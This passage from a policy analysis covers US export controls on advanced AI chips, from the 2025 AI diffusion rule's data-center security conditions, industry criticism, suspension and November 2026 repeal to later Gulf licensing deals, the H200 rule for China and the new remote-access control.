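The hoarding and double-counting objections seem particularly strong because they identify ways the rule could have failed to achieve its own aims. A cap that fills up with half-finished chips on their way to another country is a poor measure of how much AI a country can run. The strength of the population objection depends on the caps' purpose. If BIS wanted to prevent large clusters from appearing in any one place, a chip in Luxembourg mattered as much as a chip in India.

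The association also criticized universal VEU status, but for its effect on competition. It wrote that the program seemed designed to create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies, and that the location shares would limit US companies' foreign expansion without helping them build at home. It did not object to the guards, the cybersecurity standard or the vetting of staff.

Several other critics focused on the rule as a whole. TechNet (2025), a technology trade association, accepted that export controls were vital and asked the administration to review the rule. An April letter published by the Office of Rep. McCormick (2025) encouraged the Commerce Department to withdraw the rule or fundamentally change its structure. Export Compliance Daily (2025) also listed Google, OpenAI and Senate Republicans among the critics.

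#### Whether the tiers would drive countries away

Many of these critics predicted that Tier 2 countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. CSIS expected a slower change, with governments reducing their dependence on the United States much as Western governments had tried to reduce theirs on China. It also thought the rule would encourage these countries to develop open models, since published weights were exempt from the controls.

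Anthropic thought Chinese chips were too weak an alternative for this to be a serious danger. It wrote that Huawei's newest chip did only half as much computation per watt as Nvidia's best, and that Chinese factories had trouble producing enough good chips. Citing work from the think tank CNAS, it argued that by 2027, training could cost ten times as much in countries limited to older chips that complied with the controls as in countries with current ones.

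Both views could be correct over different periods. If Huawei could not make enough chips for China in 2025, it could not have supplied the Gulf as well. But a government planning data centers for the next decade might have started looking for other suppliers anyway, because it could not be sure the United States would keep selling to it.

Critics of the caps also had to explain what should replace them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that separate deals with each country would mean dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the government had the staff to handle. Staffing would also have been a problem under the diffusion rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association doubted BIS had the resources to enforce the rule, and Export Compliance Daily reported that the administration had decided to cut the bureau's budget by 10.5 percent.

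### Objections to the security conditions

Of the major companies, Oracle attacked the security standard most directly. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, its executive vice president Ken Glueck (2025) objected that the US government had designed FedRAMP High for its own sensitive data. He described the process of meeting the standard, which Oracle had been through, as "not for the faint of heart". Glueck wrote that thousands of commercial data centers did not meet it and had no reason to, and that making them do so would change the economics of building data centers around the world.

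This is a serious objection, since much of FedRAMP High has little to do with chips or weights. Glueck was responding to a draft eight days before BIS announced the rule. He expected companies to have 60 days to comply, but BIS gave them 120 days for most of the rule and a year for the cybersecurity standard. He also asked whether existing data centers would have to meet that standard. The published text did not clearly answer this. Paragraph 14 applied to "the VEU's datacenters", with no exception for older buildings or for those without controlled chips.

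Glueck went further and argued that the fear of diversion was unfounded. He wrote that companies tightly controlled the supply of AI chips, and that nobody could secretly remove large numbers of them from a US cloud company. Later events support the second claim better than the first. None of the smuggling cases described above involved chips missing from a large US cloud company's data center, but the cases do not suggest that supply was tightly controlled.

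Oracle accepted some restrictions on foreign data centers. Glueck agreed that the United States should control the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and the development of frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. He wanted BIS to identify the very large data centers, find out who controlled them and who their customers were, and regulate those. This would have kept some conduct conditions and customer checks but dropped FedRAMP High for ordinary cloud services. It would have cost less than the 2025 guidelines but offered less protection against the theft of weights from any data center it left out.

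The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in its comment to limits on the spread of models, arguing that developers need people around the world to use their models because this produces data for further research. This objection applies more to paragraph 8, which restricted where companies could store covered weights, than to the guards or the cybersecurity standard. It is also weaker against the guidelines than against a ban on foreign use, because the guidelines let customers almost anywhere use a covered model over the internet.

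#### Why the tiers and caps drew more criticism

The companies, trade groups and officials named above criticized the tiers and caps far more than the security conditions, but this may not be true of everyone affected. The comments from Anthropic, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Cato Institute are only four of the 67 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received. Companies could also submit confidential versions, which would have been a natural place to discuss weaknesses in their own security.

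The critics' interests also help explain the pattern. A cap on sales directly reduces a chip maker's revenue, while its customers pay for guards and assessors. Large US cloud companies already met much of the security standard and might have gained from it if local competitors could not meet it. The operators with the most to lose were companies like the one in Abu Dhabi, which had less influence in Washington. The caps were also more urgent because they were due to take effect eight months before the cybersecurity and staff requirements.

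Some participants wanted to keep or strengthen the security conditions while changing the rest of the rule. Senators Warren, a Democrat, and Rounds, a Republican, wrote that critics were right to call the rule overly complicated and burdensome, but they wanted its replacement to impose strong security requirements on overseas facilities and keep most AI infrastructure in the United States.

Anthropic proposed linking the two parts of the rule. Countries with strong data-center security and technology controls could move to a better tier and receive more chips. Any country with a high risk of smuggling would need an agreement with the United States before it could host data centers with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. The country would have to align its export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling or remote access by China, and stop its companies from working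 with the Chinese military.

This would have addressed part of the complaint about the tiers, because Poland could have gained access to more chips by improving security. Under the diffusion rule, a Polish company could obtain national VEU status by meeting the guidelines, but even full compliance would not have raised its cap or moved Poland onto the allied list.

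## How the rule was suspended and repealed

The diffusion rule entered the Export Administration Regulations on January 13, 2025, and most of it stayed there until November 19, 2026. BIS enforced none of the rule's new requirements in those 22 months, although they were legally in force for much of that time.

The new text replaced the old on the rule's effective date, but companies did not have to obey it until a separate compliance date. BIS (2025) gave exporters, reexporters and transferors until May 15, 2025, to comply, except with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the guidelines, for which the deadline was January 15, 2026. BIS did not list data centers that only receive chips, but it must have meant to include them, because those three paragraphs set duties for the validated end user.

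| Date | Event | Status of the 19 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The rule takes effect | In the regulations, but compliance not yet due |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce announces that it will not enforce the rule | No change to the text |
| May 15, 2025 | First compliance date | 16 paragraphs in force on paper |
| January 15, 2026 | Second compliance date | All 19 in force on paper |
| May 12, 2026 | Government Accountability Office decision | No change |
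| May 31, 2026 | BIS guidance on older license requirements | No change |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS repeals most of the rule | Very probably removed |

### The announcement of May 2025

Commerce issued a press release two days before the first compliance date. In it, the department said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler had told BIS enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department planned to publish a formal rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later.

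According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, Commerce said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and undermined US diplomatic relations. The diplomatic complaint was about the rule's country groups. Kharon quotes Commerce's press release as saying that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

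Neither reason is an objection to physical security or staff vetting at data centers. Commerce could have dropped the tiers and caps and kept the 19 paragraphs, which is in substance what Senators Warren and Rounds later wanted. But the paragraphs bound only companies that sought VEU status, and most companies would have sought it because they needed licenses. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide license requirement, a Malaysian data center with no Chinese parent could buy chips without approval, so it had no reason to accept the conditions. The Abu Dhabi company still needed a license because exports to the United Arab Emirates had required one since 2023.

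If that company had tried to apply in June 2025, it would have found the VEU rules confusing. The 2025 text had replaced the 2024 text in the regulations, and BIS's decision not to enforce the 2025 text did not restore the 2024 text. Formally, the company could apply only for national VEU status, and it would have had to certify that it would follow guidelines BIS did not intend to enforce.

Commerce also published two versions of the press release. It "announced" a rescission in the web version, dated May 13, but "initiated" one in the PDF, dated May 12. The difference later mattered because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. Chemical Facility Security News (2026) reported that the department's published plan was to rescind only "portions" of the rule's changes, and that BIS withdrew a draft replacement from White House review in March 2026.

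### The Government Accountability Office's decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to submit each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has a limited period to reject the rule through special procedures.

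In GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), the office treated the press release as two separate actions.

Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process of rescinding the diffusion rule, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until rescission was complete. GAO agreed that there was nothing to review yet, since Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal or replace the rule.

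GAO found that Commerce's order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule and had to be submitted to Congress. The order came from a federal agency, applied to every regulated company, had future effect and carried out a policy. It was also final, because Commerce had not asked for comments on it or presented it as a draft.

The main dispute was over an exception for rules about an agency's own procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders. Commerce argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. It cited two decisions in which GAO had applied the exception, one to a Justice Department policy of prosecuting everyone who entered the country illegally and the other to the end of a program that sent some migrants to Mexico to wait for their hearings. GAO replied that in both cases immigration law had stayed the same and only the government's way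 of applying it had changed.

GAO thought a decision from January 2026 was a closer match. The federal regulator of credit unions had announced that some credit unions no longer had to report their overdraft fee income, and GAO had found that this changed their obligations. Commerce had similarly relieved companies of duties to obtain licenses and file reports. GAO also cited Commerce's own statement that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

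A 2024 GAO decision supports a reasonable objection to this distinction. GAO decided that the Education Department did not need to submit its twelve-month policy of sparing student borrowers the usual penalties for missed payments, because the payments remained due and interest kept accruing. Commerce could make much the same argument, since the diffusion rule's license requirements also remained in the regulations. The better argument for GAO's conclusion about Commerce is that the Education Department planned to resume penalties after a year, while Commerce planned never to enforce the diffusion rule.

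#### What the decision changed

GAO could not order Commerce to enforce the rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO confirmed that BIS had not submitted the press release to Congress, and BIS did not say whether it would. To reject the non-enforcement policy, Congress would have needed President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that nothing validly excused companies from complying. The Export Control Reform Act gives the government five years to bring a case, so a supplier that shipped chips to an ordinary Malaysian company without a license in June 2025 might, in theory, have faced penalty proceedings as late as June 2030. Pillsbury also warned about General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which bars people from dealing in goods they know were exported illegally. This could have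 created problems for a company that later financed or serviced the same chips.

The practical risk was probably small. A supplier could have argued that it relied on a public statement by the enforcing agency, and BIS would have struggled to justify punishing conduct it had told companies it would tolerate. A future administration with a different policy would have faced the same difficulty.

The decision confirmed that the 19 paragraphs were still law, but it did not give any company a new reason to follow them. They applied in full only to VEUs, though companies that stored covered weights abroad under the exception for listed allied countries faced the theoretical risk that Pillsbury described.

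### Which older license requirements survived

The diffusion rule had added new requirements and moved an older one, so it was unclear how much BIS had stopped enforcing. The older requirement, a worldwide license requirement for Chinese-owned and similar buyers, had been in force since November 17, 2023. BIS originally put it in § 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025, BIS moved the part covering the most powerful chips into § 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide license requirement.

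A supplier selling servers to a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a license in 2024. By the summer of 2025, the only provision that required one was part of the diffusion rule, and BIS had announced that it was not enforcing that rule's new requirements. The supplier might have concluded that it could ship without a license.

BIS rejected that conclusion a year later. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on May 31, states that the bureau was still enforcing the 2023 requirement. Its non-enforcement policy covered shipments under § 742.6 only if the buyer had no headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS was therefore enforcing a single paragraph of the regulations against some buyers but not others.

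It is disputed whether Chinese companies had been able to use the gap. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Trump administration officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed. The guidance came just over a year after the May 2025 announcement, so the article's figure of 18 months for the gap is too long.

BIS's treatment of chips already in use suggests it thought some suppliers might have misunderstood. It wrote that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide" data-center operators to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips. This protected honest operators from a sudden shutdown, but it did not permit new shipments to Chinese-owned companies. BIS also referred companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations.

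The guidance did not mention the VEU program. The earlier regulations had required a license for the Emirates, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier says the informal rescission left them all in place, so nothing changed for the Abu Dhabi company.

### What BIS repealed and kept

BIS changed the regulations through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule it published on November 19, 2026. Such a rule takes effect before the public has commented on it, and the agency can revise it afterward. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

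BIS wrote that it was formally rescinding the diffusion rule, which "has never been enforced", in the same document that introduced a new control on remote access. Most of the public attention went to the remote-access control. The two most detailed law-firm and newsletter accounts are from Morrison Foerster and from Gayed (2026), whose *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* is an article for investors.

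| Part of the diffusion rule | Result in November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement for every country | Repealed; replaced by one for three country groups and five added countries | BIS, Morrison Foerster |
| Control on covered model weights (4E091) | Repealed | Morrison Foerster, Gayed |
| Exception for companies in listed allied countries, and the list itself | Repealed | Gayed |
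| Exception for small orders | Repealed | Gayed |
| Red flag 28, on training models for foreign customers | Repealed | Gayed |
| Exception for chip development and manufacturing (ACM) | Kept | Morrison Foerster |
| Worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made advanced chips | Kept | Morrison Foerster |

The two surviving parts concern how companies make chips and which chips the United States can control.

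The removal of entry 4E091 ended its license requirement for developers keeping unpublished models in Abu Dhabi. It also left the regulations without a definition of *covered model weights*, the information that paragraphs 7, 8 and 15(c) were written to control. The regulations therefore no longer defined which models needed separate machines or limits on outgoing data.

### The data-center program after the repeal

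BIS created the 2025 guidelines and the 2024 program in separate rules, so the repeal could have affected them differently. The diffusion rule added Supplement No. 10, which contained the 19 paragraphs, and CustomsMobile shows that the supplement was still in the regulations in August 2026. But BIS described its November rule as rescinding the diffusion rule's changes, and the supplement is plainly one of them.

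Supplement No. 10 would also have made little sense if BIS had kept it. Paragraphs 6, 7 and 8 depended on the list of allied countries, and Gayed reports that BIS deleted that list. Without it, a US cloud company could not have worked out how many chips it could place outside those countries.

The status of the 2024 program is much less clear. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) established the program three months before the diffusion rule, and it did not depend on the allied list or entry 4E091. If BIS only reversed the changes of January 2025, the 2024 text should have returned. Pillsbury had written in May 2026 that a formal rescission could restore the regulations in place just before the diffusion rule.

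Gayed, by contrast, writes that BIS "removed the Data Center VEU framework from 15 CFR 748.15", the main VEU regulation. Taken literally, this means data centers can no longer obtain VEU status of any kind. But elsewhere in the same article he writes that BIS removed the program's "caps" or "cap structure", which existed only in the 2025 version. He also treats the program as part of the diffusion rule and does not mention that it was older. He may therefore have meant that BIS removed only the universal and national approvals.

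The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary does not resolve this. The bureau listed part 748 among the ten parts of the regulations it amended, but neither the summary nor its press release mentions validated end users.

| Provision | Added or changed in October 2024 | Added or changed in January 2025 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 748.15, the main VEU regulation | Data-center VEUs added | Split into universal and national VEUs | Universal and national VEUs very probably gone; return of the 2024 version unconfirmed |
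| Supplement No. 7, the public list | Opened to data centers | To include national VEUs | Older entries for China and India come from neither rule, so the repeal gave no reason to remove them |
| Supplement No. 8, the application | Part B added for data centers | Part B revised | Unconfirmed whether the 2024 version of part B returned |
| Supplement No. 10, the 19 paragraphs | Did not exist | Created | Very probably removed |

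There is good evidence that the 19 paragraphs were removed, but the only evidence that the 2024 program ended is one ambiguous sentence in an investor newsletter.

The Abu Dhabi company's options depend on how BIS changed § 748.15. If BIS restored the regulation as it stood in November 2024, which is reproduced in BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the company can again apply for an approval with conditions tailored to it. If BIS removed data centers from the regulation, the company needs ordinary licenses or some other form of approval. In either case, it does not have to follow the 19 paragraphs, although BIS could still ask for some of the same measures.

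### The record of approvals

No known public record shows that BIS ever gave a data center VEU status. An approval should have been fairly easy to find. In its notice, the Census Bureau said that BIS would list approved national VEUs in Supplement No. 7, and it referred exporters using the universal VEU code to the same supplement for the names of eligible companies. A national VEU could list its corporate address instead of the data center's, so an entry might not have revealed where the chips were, but it would still have named the company.

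The customs codes show that the government had prepared its filing system for shipments to VEUs. An agency has to do this before the first shipment can take place, so the codes are not evidence of an approval.

Companies also had little time to prepare an application and win the committee's approval. The 2024 program existed in its original form for 103 days, from October 2, 2024, to January 13, 2025. Commerce announced 120 days later that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. A quick applicant could have finished in either period, but only if BIS had acted unusually fast on a new kind of approval.

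In the known changes to the VEU list after May 2025, BIS removed the three Korean-owned chip factories in China, which were unrelated to data centers.

This is good reason to doubt that BIS approved any data center, but it is not proof. BIS's statement that it never enforced the diffusion rule is not proof either, because an agency can grant an approval without enforcing its conditions. The successive versions of Supplement No. 7 from October 2024 to November 2026 would show conclusively whether BIS approved any.

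Even if BIS did approve a data center, it never held that data center to the 19 paragraphs of security requirements, because it stopped enforcing the rule before compliance was due.

BIS could have approved recipients in advance even if the VEU list were empty. By July 2026, the regulations had a separate supplement for approved recipients of advanced computing items in the United Arab Emirates, as the title of CustomsMobile's *Approved Ultimate Consignees and End Users for Advanced Computing Items* indicates.

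## Security conditions on chip exports since 2025

BIS never enforced the 19 paragraphs, but the US government kept asking for security measures when it approved large chip sales. It put some in agreements with particular companies, some in a rule on chips for China, and some in a worldwide control on remote access. The agreements probably contain the most detailed requirements for running a data center, but neither the government nor the companies have published them in full. The rules are public and mostly concern who may use the chips.

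### Agreements with Gulf companies

#### Microsoft and G42

The first of these agreements is older than the diffusion rule. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose Chinese suppliers and partners had worried US officials. As part of the deal, the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" after consulting the US and Emirati governments, which were not parties to it. Microsoft called the agreement binding and said it covered the secure and responsible development of AI, but did not publish the text.

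Journalists reported some terms of Microsoft's agreement with G42. According to The New York Times, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. This arrangement relied on Microsoft to enforce US security policy against its own business partner. Microsoft could learn much more about G42's data centers than an official on a short visit, but it owned part of G42 and sold services through it, so it had less reason than BIS to punish a violation.

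Axios reported in December 2024 that the Commerce Department had licensed chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the Emirates on condition that Microsoft deny access to personnel from arms-embargoed countries or on the Entity List. The limits reportedly covered anyone working for an organization with headquarters in China. These terms closely resemble the sample conditions BIS had published two months earlier for the 2024 data-center program. If the report is accurate, BIS could obtain much the same promises through an ordinary export license, without granting VEU status.

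Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, to the Emirates under licenses from the Biden administration, and that in September 2025 it had received licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so if Microsoft compared the chips by TPP, the new licenses covered the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s. The company said it had met strict cybersecurity and national-security conditions, but did not list them.

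#### The approvals for G42 and Humain

President Trump visited the Gulf in the same week that Commerce announced it would not enforce the diffusion rule. The White House said that the Emirates had promised to align their security regulations more closely with those of the United States and to protect US technology from diversion. They had also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. Like the rule that US companies with universal VEU status keep half their computing power in the United States, this promise tied growth abroad to growth in the United States, but neither would make a data center in Abu Dhabi more secure against theft.

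Reuters reported that a preliminary plan would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for US companies building there. Nvidia announced that it would supply 18,000 GB300 chips to Humain, a new state-owned Saudi AI company, the first of several hundred thousand over five years.

The approvals that followed were smaller. In November 2025, Commerce authorized G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. By Nvidia's figures, one GB300 processor performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 60,000. The combined TPP of 35,000 processors is 2.1 billion, equal to that of about 133,000 H100s. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a board with two such processors, which would double the total. On either count, Commerce approved more for each company than the diffusion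 rule would have let a national VEU install in one country by the end of 2025, which was at most 100,000 H100s.

Commerce said the approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and that BIS would monitor their compliance. G42 said it would run the chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, its own set of compliance procedures. The public statements left out most of what someone would need to know to compare these terms with the 2025 guidelines:

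- which cybersecurity standard applies, and whether an outside assessor checks it;
- what the companies report, and how often;
- how much computing power Chinese customers may rent, if any;
- whether the companies must vet their staff or prevent human rights abuses;
- what happens if one of them breaks a condition.

BIS could have published a general security standard for these two approvals without revealing anything about a particular building, as it did with all 19 paragraphs in 2025. Some details are reasonably kept secret, since a description of the guards' routine would help a thief and a customer list is commercially sensitive. But without a published standard, a company in Poland or India that wants a similar approval cannot tell what it would have to build, and nobody outside the government can judge whether "rigorous" means something like FedRAMP High or only basic physical security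 and the company's assurances.

By July 2026, the regulations included a list of approved recipients in the Emirates, which is a more public form of approval than a press statement. But a list of names would not reveal the conditions each recipient accepted.

### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

The most detailed public conditions since 2025 apply to buyers in China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 there, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that policy into the regulations on January 15. BIS had previously presumed it would deny licenses to ship such chips to China or Macau. It now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

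The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 (15,824) but more and faster memory. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just high enough to include it.

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to provide a certification with supporting information. The main conditions are:

- *US supply.* The sale must not delay orders from US customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
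- *Volume.* Total exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what US customers have received.
- *Barred users.* The chips may not be for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and barred parties may not have remote access.
- *Customer checks.* The buyer must describe how it screens customers to prevent such access.
- *Remote users.* The exporter must list intended cloud customers in China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries, and those with parent companies there.
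- *Model weights.* A cloud provider may not send weights trained on the chips to users whom the license application did not disclose, unless BIS authorizes it.
- *Physical security.* The exporter must describe the buyer's measures.
- *Testing.* An independent laboratory in the United States must check every shipment.

#### Security and testing

BIS wrote in the rule's summary that the recipient must have "demonstrated sufficient security procedures". The binding text is weaker because it requires only a description of physical security and sets no minimum. It has no equivalent of the 2025 guidelines' requirements for FedRAMP High security, annual outside assessments and staff vetting. A buyer in Shanghai can therefore qualify for review without meeting any of the three requirements that would have applied to a national VEU in Poland.

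This is stricter than it sounds, because BIS can reject an application if the description is unsatisfactory, and it can add conditions to a license. The chips also have to stay below performance limits that did not apply to VEUs. But the main danger in China is that the buyer's own government might want to use the chips, and it can order the guards to let it in. Stronger physical security would do little to prevent this, so the rule depends heavily on whether the buyer is honest and able to refuse.

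The laboratory confirms that the chips' computing power, memory bandwidth and other specifications are no higher than the exporter stated, and it can do so by testing a sample it chooses from each batch. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. Independent testing could stop a supplier from shipping a better chip under a false label, a type of fraud that the 2025 guidelines did not require anyone outside the sale to look for. The laboratory does not check the buyer, and its tests cannot show where the chips go afterward.

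BIS expected the rule to add 100 license applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems far too little time for a cloud provider to prepare even its list of remote users.

#### Remote users and weights

The list of remote users restores a customer disclosure that BIS stopped requiring from universal VEUs in January 2025. A large Chinese cloud company's list could include thousands of names, and its customers would change after BIS approved the license. The rule covers "intended" users at the time of application and sets no schedule for updating the list.

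The condition on weights is broader than the old control on covered model weights because it has no threshold of 10^26 operations and no exception for publication. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and posting them publicly sends them to users whom no applicant could have named in an application. Read literally, the condition would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s. BIS may not have intended this, since its 2025 guidelines expressly allowed intentional publication.

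#### Which sales qualify

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped to those users from other countries and for chips going to a Chinese company's data center outside China. A Chinese company could therefore receive an H200 in Shanghai after a case-by-case review but would probably be denied a license for the same chip in Malaysia.

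A rule meant only to prevent diversion would be unlikely to produce that result, because US officials can usually inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in Shanghai. The supply and volume conditions are meant to keep China from getting more computing power than the United States, or getting it first, and they also have little to do with security at the buyer's site. The diffusion rule's location shares had a similar purpose, but BIS now compares a chip's total sales to China with its US sales, rather than what each company holds at foreign sites with its whole stock.

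The rule may not have led to many chip exports so far. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

### The withdrawn draft and the exports program

Commerce promised in May 2025 to replace the diffusion rule, and in February 2026 it sent a draft to the White House for review. Bloomberg and Reuters described versions of the draft in early March. According to these reports, it would have required US permission for exports of advanced AI chips to nearly every country, with requirements that rose with the size of the purchase:

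- For up to about 1,000 GB300s, officials would have carried out a simple review.
- Buyers of larger clusters would have needed clearance in advance, and might have had to disclose details of their business and admit US inspectors.
- For about 200,000 or more in one country, the host government would have had to make security promises and invest in AI in the United States.

At a TPP of 60,000 per chip, 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the yearly amount a company could have received without a license under the diffusion rule. The reported draft had no list of favored countries, so it would have addressed some of the complaints from Poland and Switzerland. It would also have extended the Gulf model of combining security promises with investment to other large buyers. Commerce said at the time that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach behind the Middle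 East agreements, and that it would not return to the diffusion rule.

Commerce withdrew the draft about a week later. The government never published it, so the reports are the only evidence of its terms. Officials may have changed the terms before withdrawing the draft. No general standard for foreign data centers has replaced the 19 paragraphs.

The American AI Exports Program does not contain one either. President Trump created the program by executive order in July 2025 to promote sales of complete packages of US hardware, models and applications. Groups of companies propose a package for a particular country or region, and the groups the government selects can receive help such as federal loans and diplomatic support. Each package must include "measures to ensure the security and cybersecurity of AI models and systems" and comply with export controls and the Treasury's rules on foreign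 investment.

The order does not specify security measures, and selection for the program does not replace an export license. The program is closer to the 2024 data-center application than to the 2025 guidelines, because companies describe their own security arrangements and officials decide whether they are good enough. Officials could use the selection process to favor packages with strong security, and a company that wants a federal loan has more reason to offer strong security than one that wants only a license.

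### The 2026 control on remote access

One subject of the 2025 guidelines was the customers who rent the chips. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on such customers that applies to data centers in general. The new control, § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the sender knows the center will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 TPP. At 15,824 TPP per chip, that is about 760 H100s.

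The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI, following an executive order on terminology, but covers the same kinds of chips as before.

#### How the threshold works

The threshold is much stricter than paragraph 7 of the 2025 guidelines, which would have let an unlisted Chinese developer rent 10,000 H100s for 90 days without permission from BIS. Under § 744.24, a data center needs a license to supply about 760 H100s, a thirteenth of that number. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take about ten and a half years to complete 10^26 operations and almost four months to complete DeepSeek V3's final training run.

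Newer chips reach the limit in smaller numbers. Each GB300 processor has a TPP of 60,000, so 200 of them reach it. That is fewer than three of the 72-processor racks in which Nvidia sells them.

BIS also dropped the exemption for inference. It wrote that the control would prevent the use of chips at a level that can support the "training or running" of advanced models. Operators therefore no longer have to determine whether a customer is training a model or running one, which was one of the main problems with enforcing paragraph 7.

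TPP measures the chips' maximum speed, not the total computing they do. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a day exceeds it, although the first company receives about 320 times as much computing.

How to count several customers is less clear. BIS refers in the preamble to supplying the computing power to "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster describes an aggregate threshold for the data center's supply to "companies". Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 100 H100s to each of eight unrelated Chinese firms. Each firm is far below the threshold, but together they are slightly above it, so a cautious operator would add them.

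#### Linked data centers

The count covers a single data center or a group of linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. If the Malaysian operator has three linked sites and rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each, its total is 900 and it needs a license, but if the sites run separately, each is well below the limit.

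This partly closes the gap that split training left in paragraph 7, because a company cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one cluster among neighboring buildings. It does not clearly prevent a Chinese developer from renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Training one large model across ten companies' networks would be slow and awkward, but running a finished model on them would be fairly easy, since each site could hold its own copy and serve different users.

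Large cloud companies connect their data centers so that work can move between them. A company with dozens of foreign data centers might therefore have to count nearly all of its Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest.

#### Changes of use

BIS required a license for a change of use after the original export, such as when an operator buys chips for local customers and rents them to a Chinese company a year later. The duty to get the license falls on the data center's owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer, even if that person took no part in the original purchase. For example, an investor that bought a bankrupt data center and signed a new Chinese customer would need a license.

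The largest legal difference between Section 744.24 and the VEU program is reach. The 2025 guidelines bound only companies that sought VEU status, while Section 744.24 applies to the chips wherever they are, including in Germany or Japan. It also covers chips built into a foreign-made machine, however small their share of its value.

BIS still controls the hardware, and it treats using that hardware to supply Chinese companies with computing power as a use that needs a license. It therefore did not have to declare that renting out a chip is an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule materially narrows the bureau's older view of cloud services without entirely overturning it. The control seems not to reach a data center in Virginia, because its chips have not been exported.

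#### The 90-day provision

Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold on November 19, 2026, have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Those that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions".

The threat is strongest against operators that still need chips. An operator that has filled its data halls and plans no expansion has less to lose, at least until its chips become outdated. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, and if BIS changes the threshold in response, operators may have less than a month to adjust.

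Morrison Foerster writes that BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies remote access. An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion could reasonably object if BIS now treated its old contracts as violations, but it would have a weaker case for continuing those contracts without a license after February.

#### Recommender systems

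BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows each user. It cited online retailers and social media companies as examples and wrote that their systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception could matter a great deal to Chinese companies with customers abroad. For example, a Chinese video app with users in Indonesia has an ordinary reason to run its recommendations on chips nearby.

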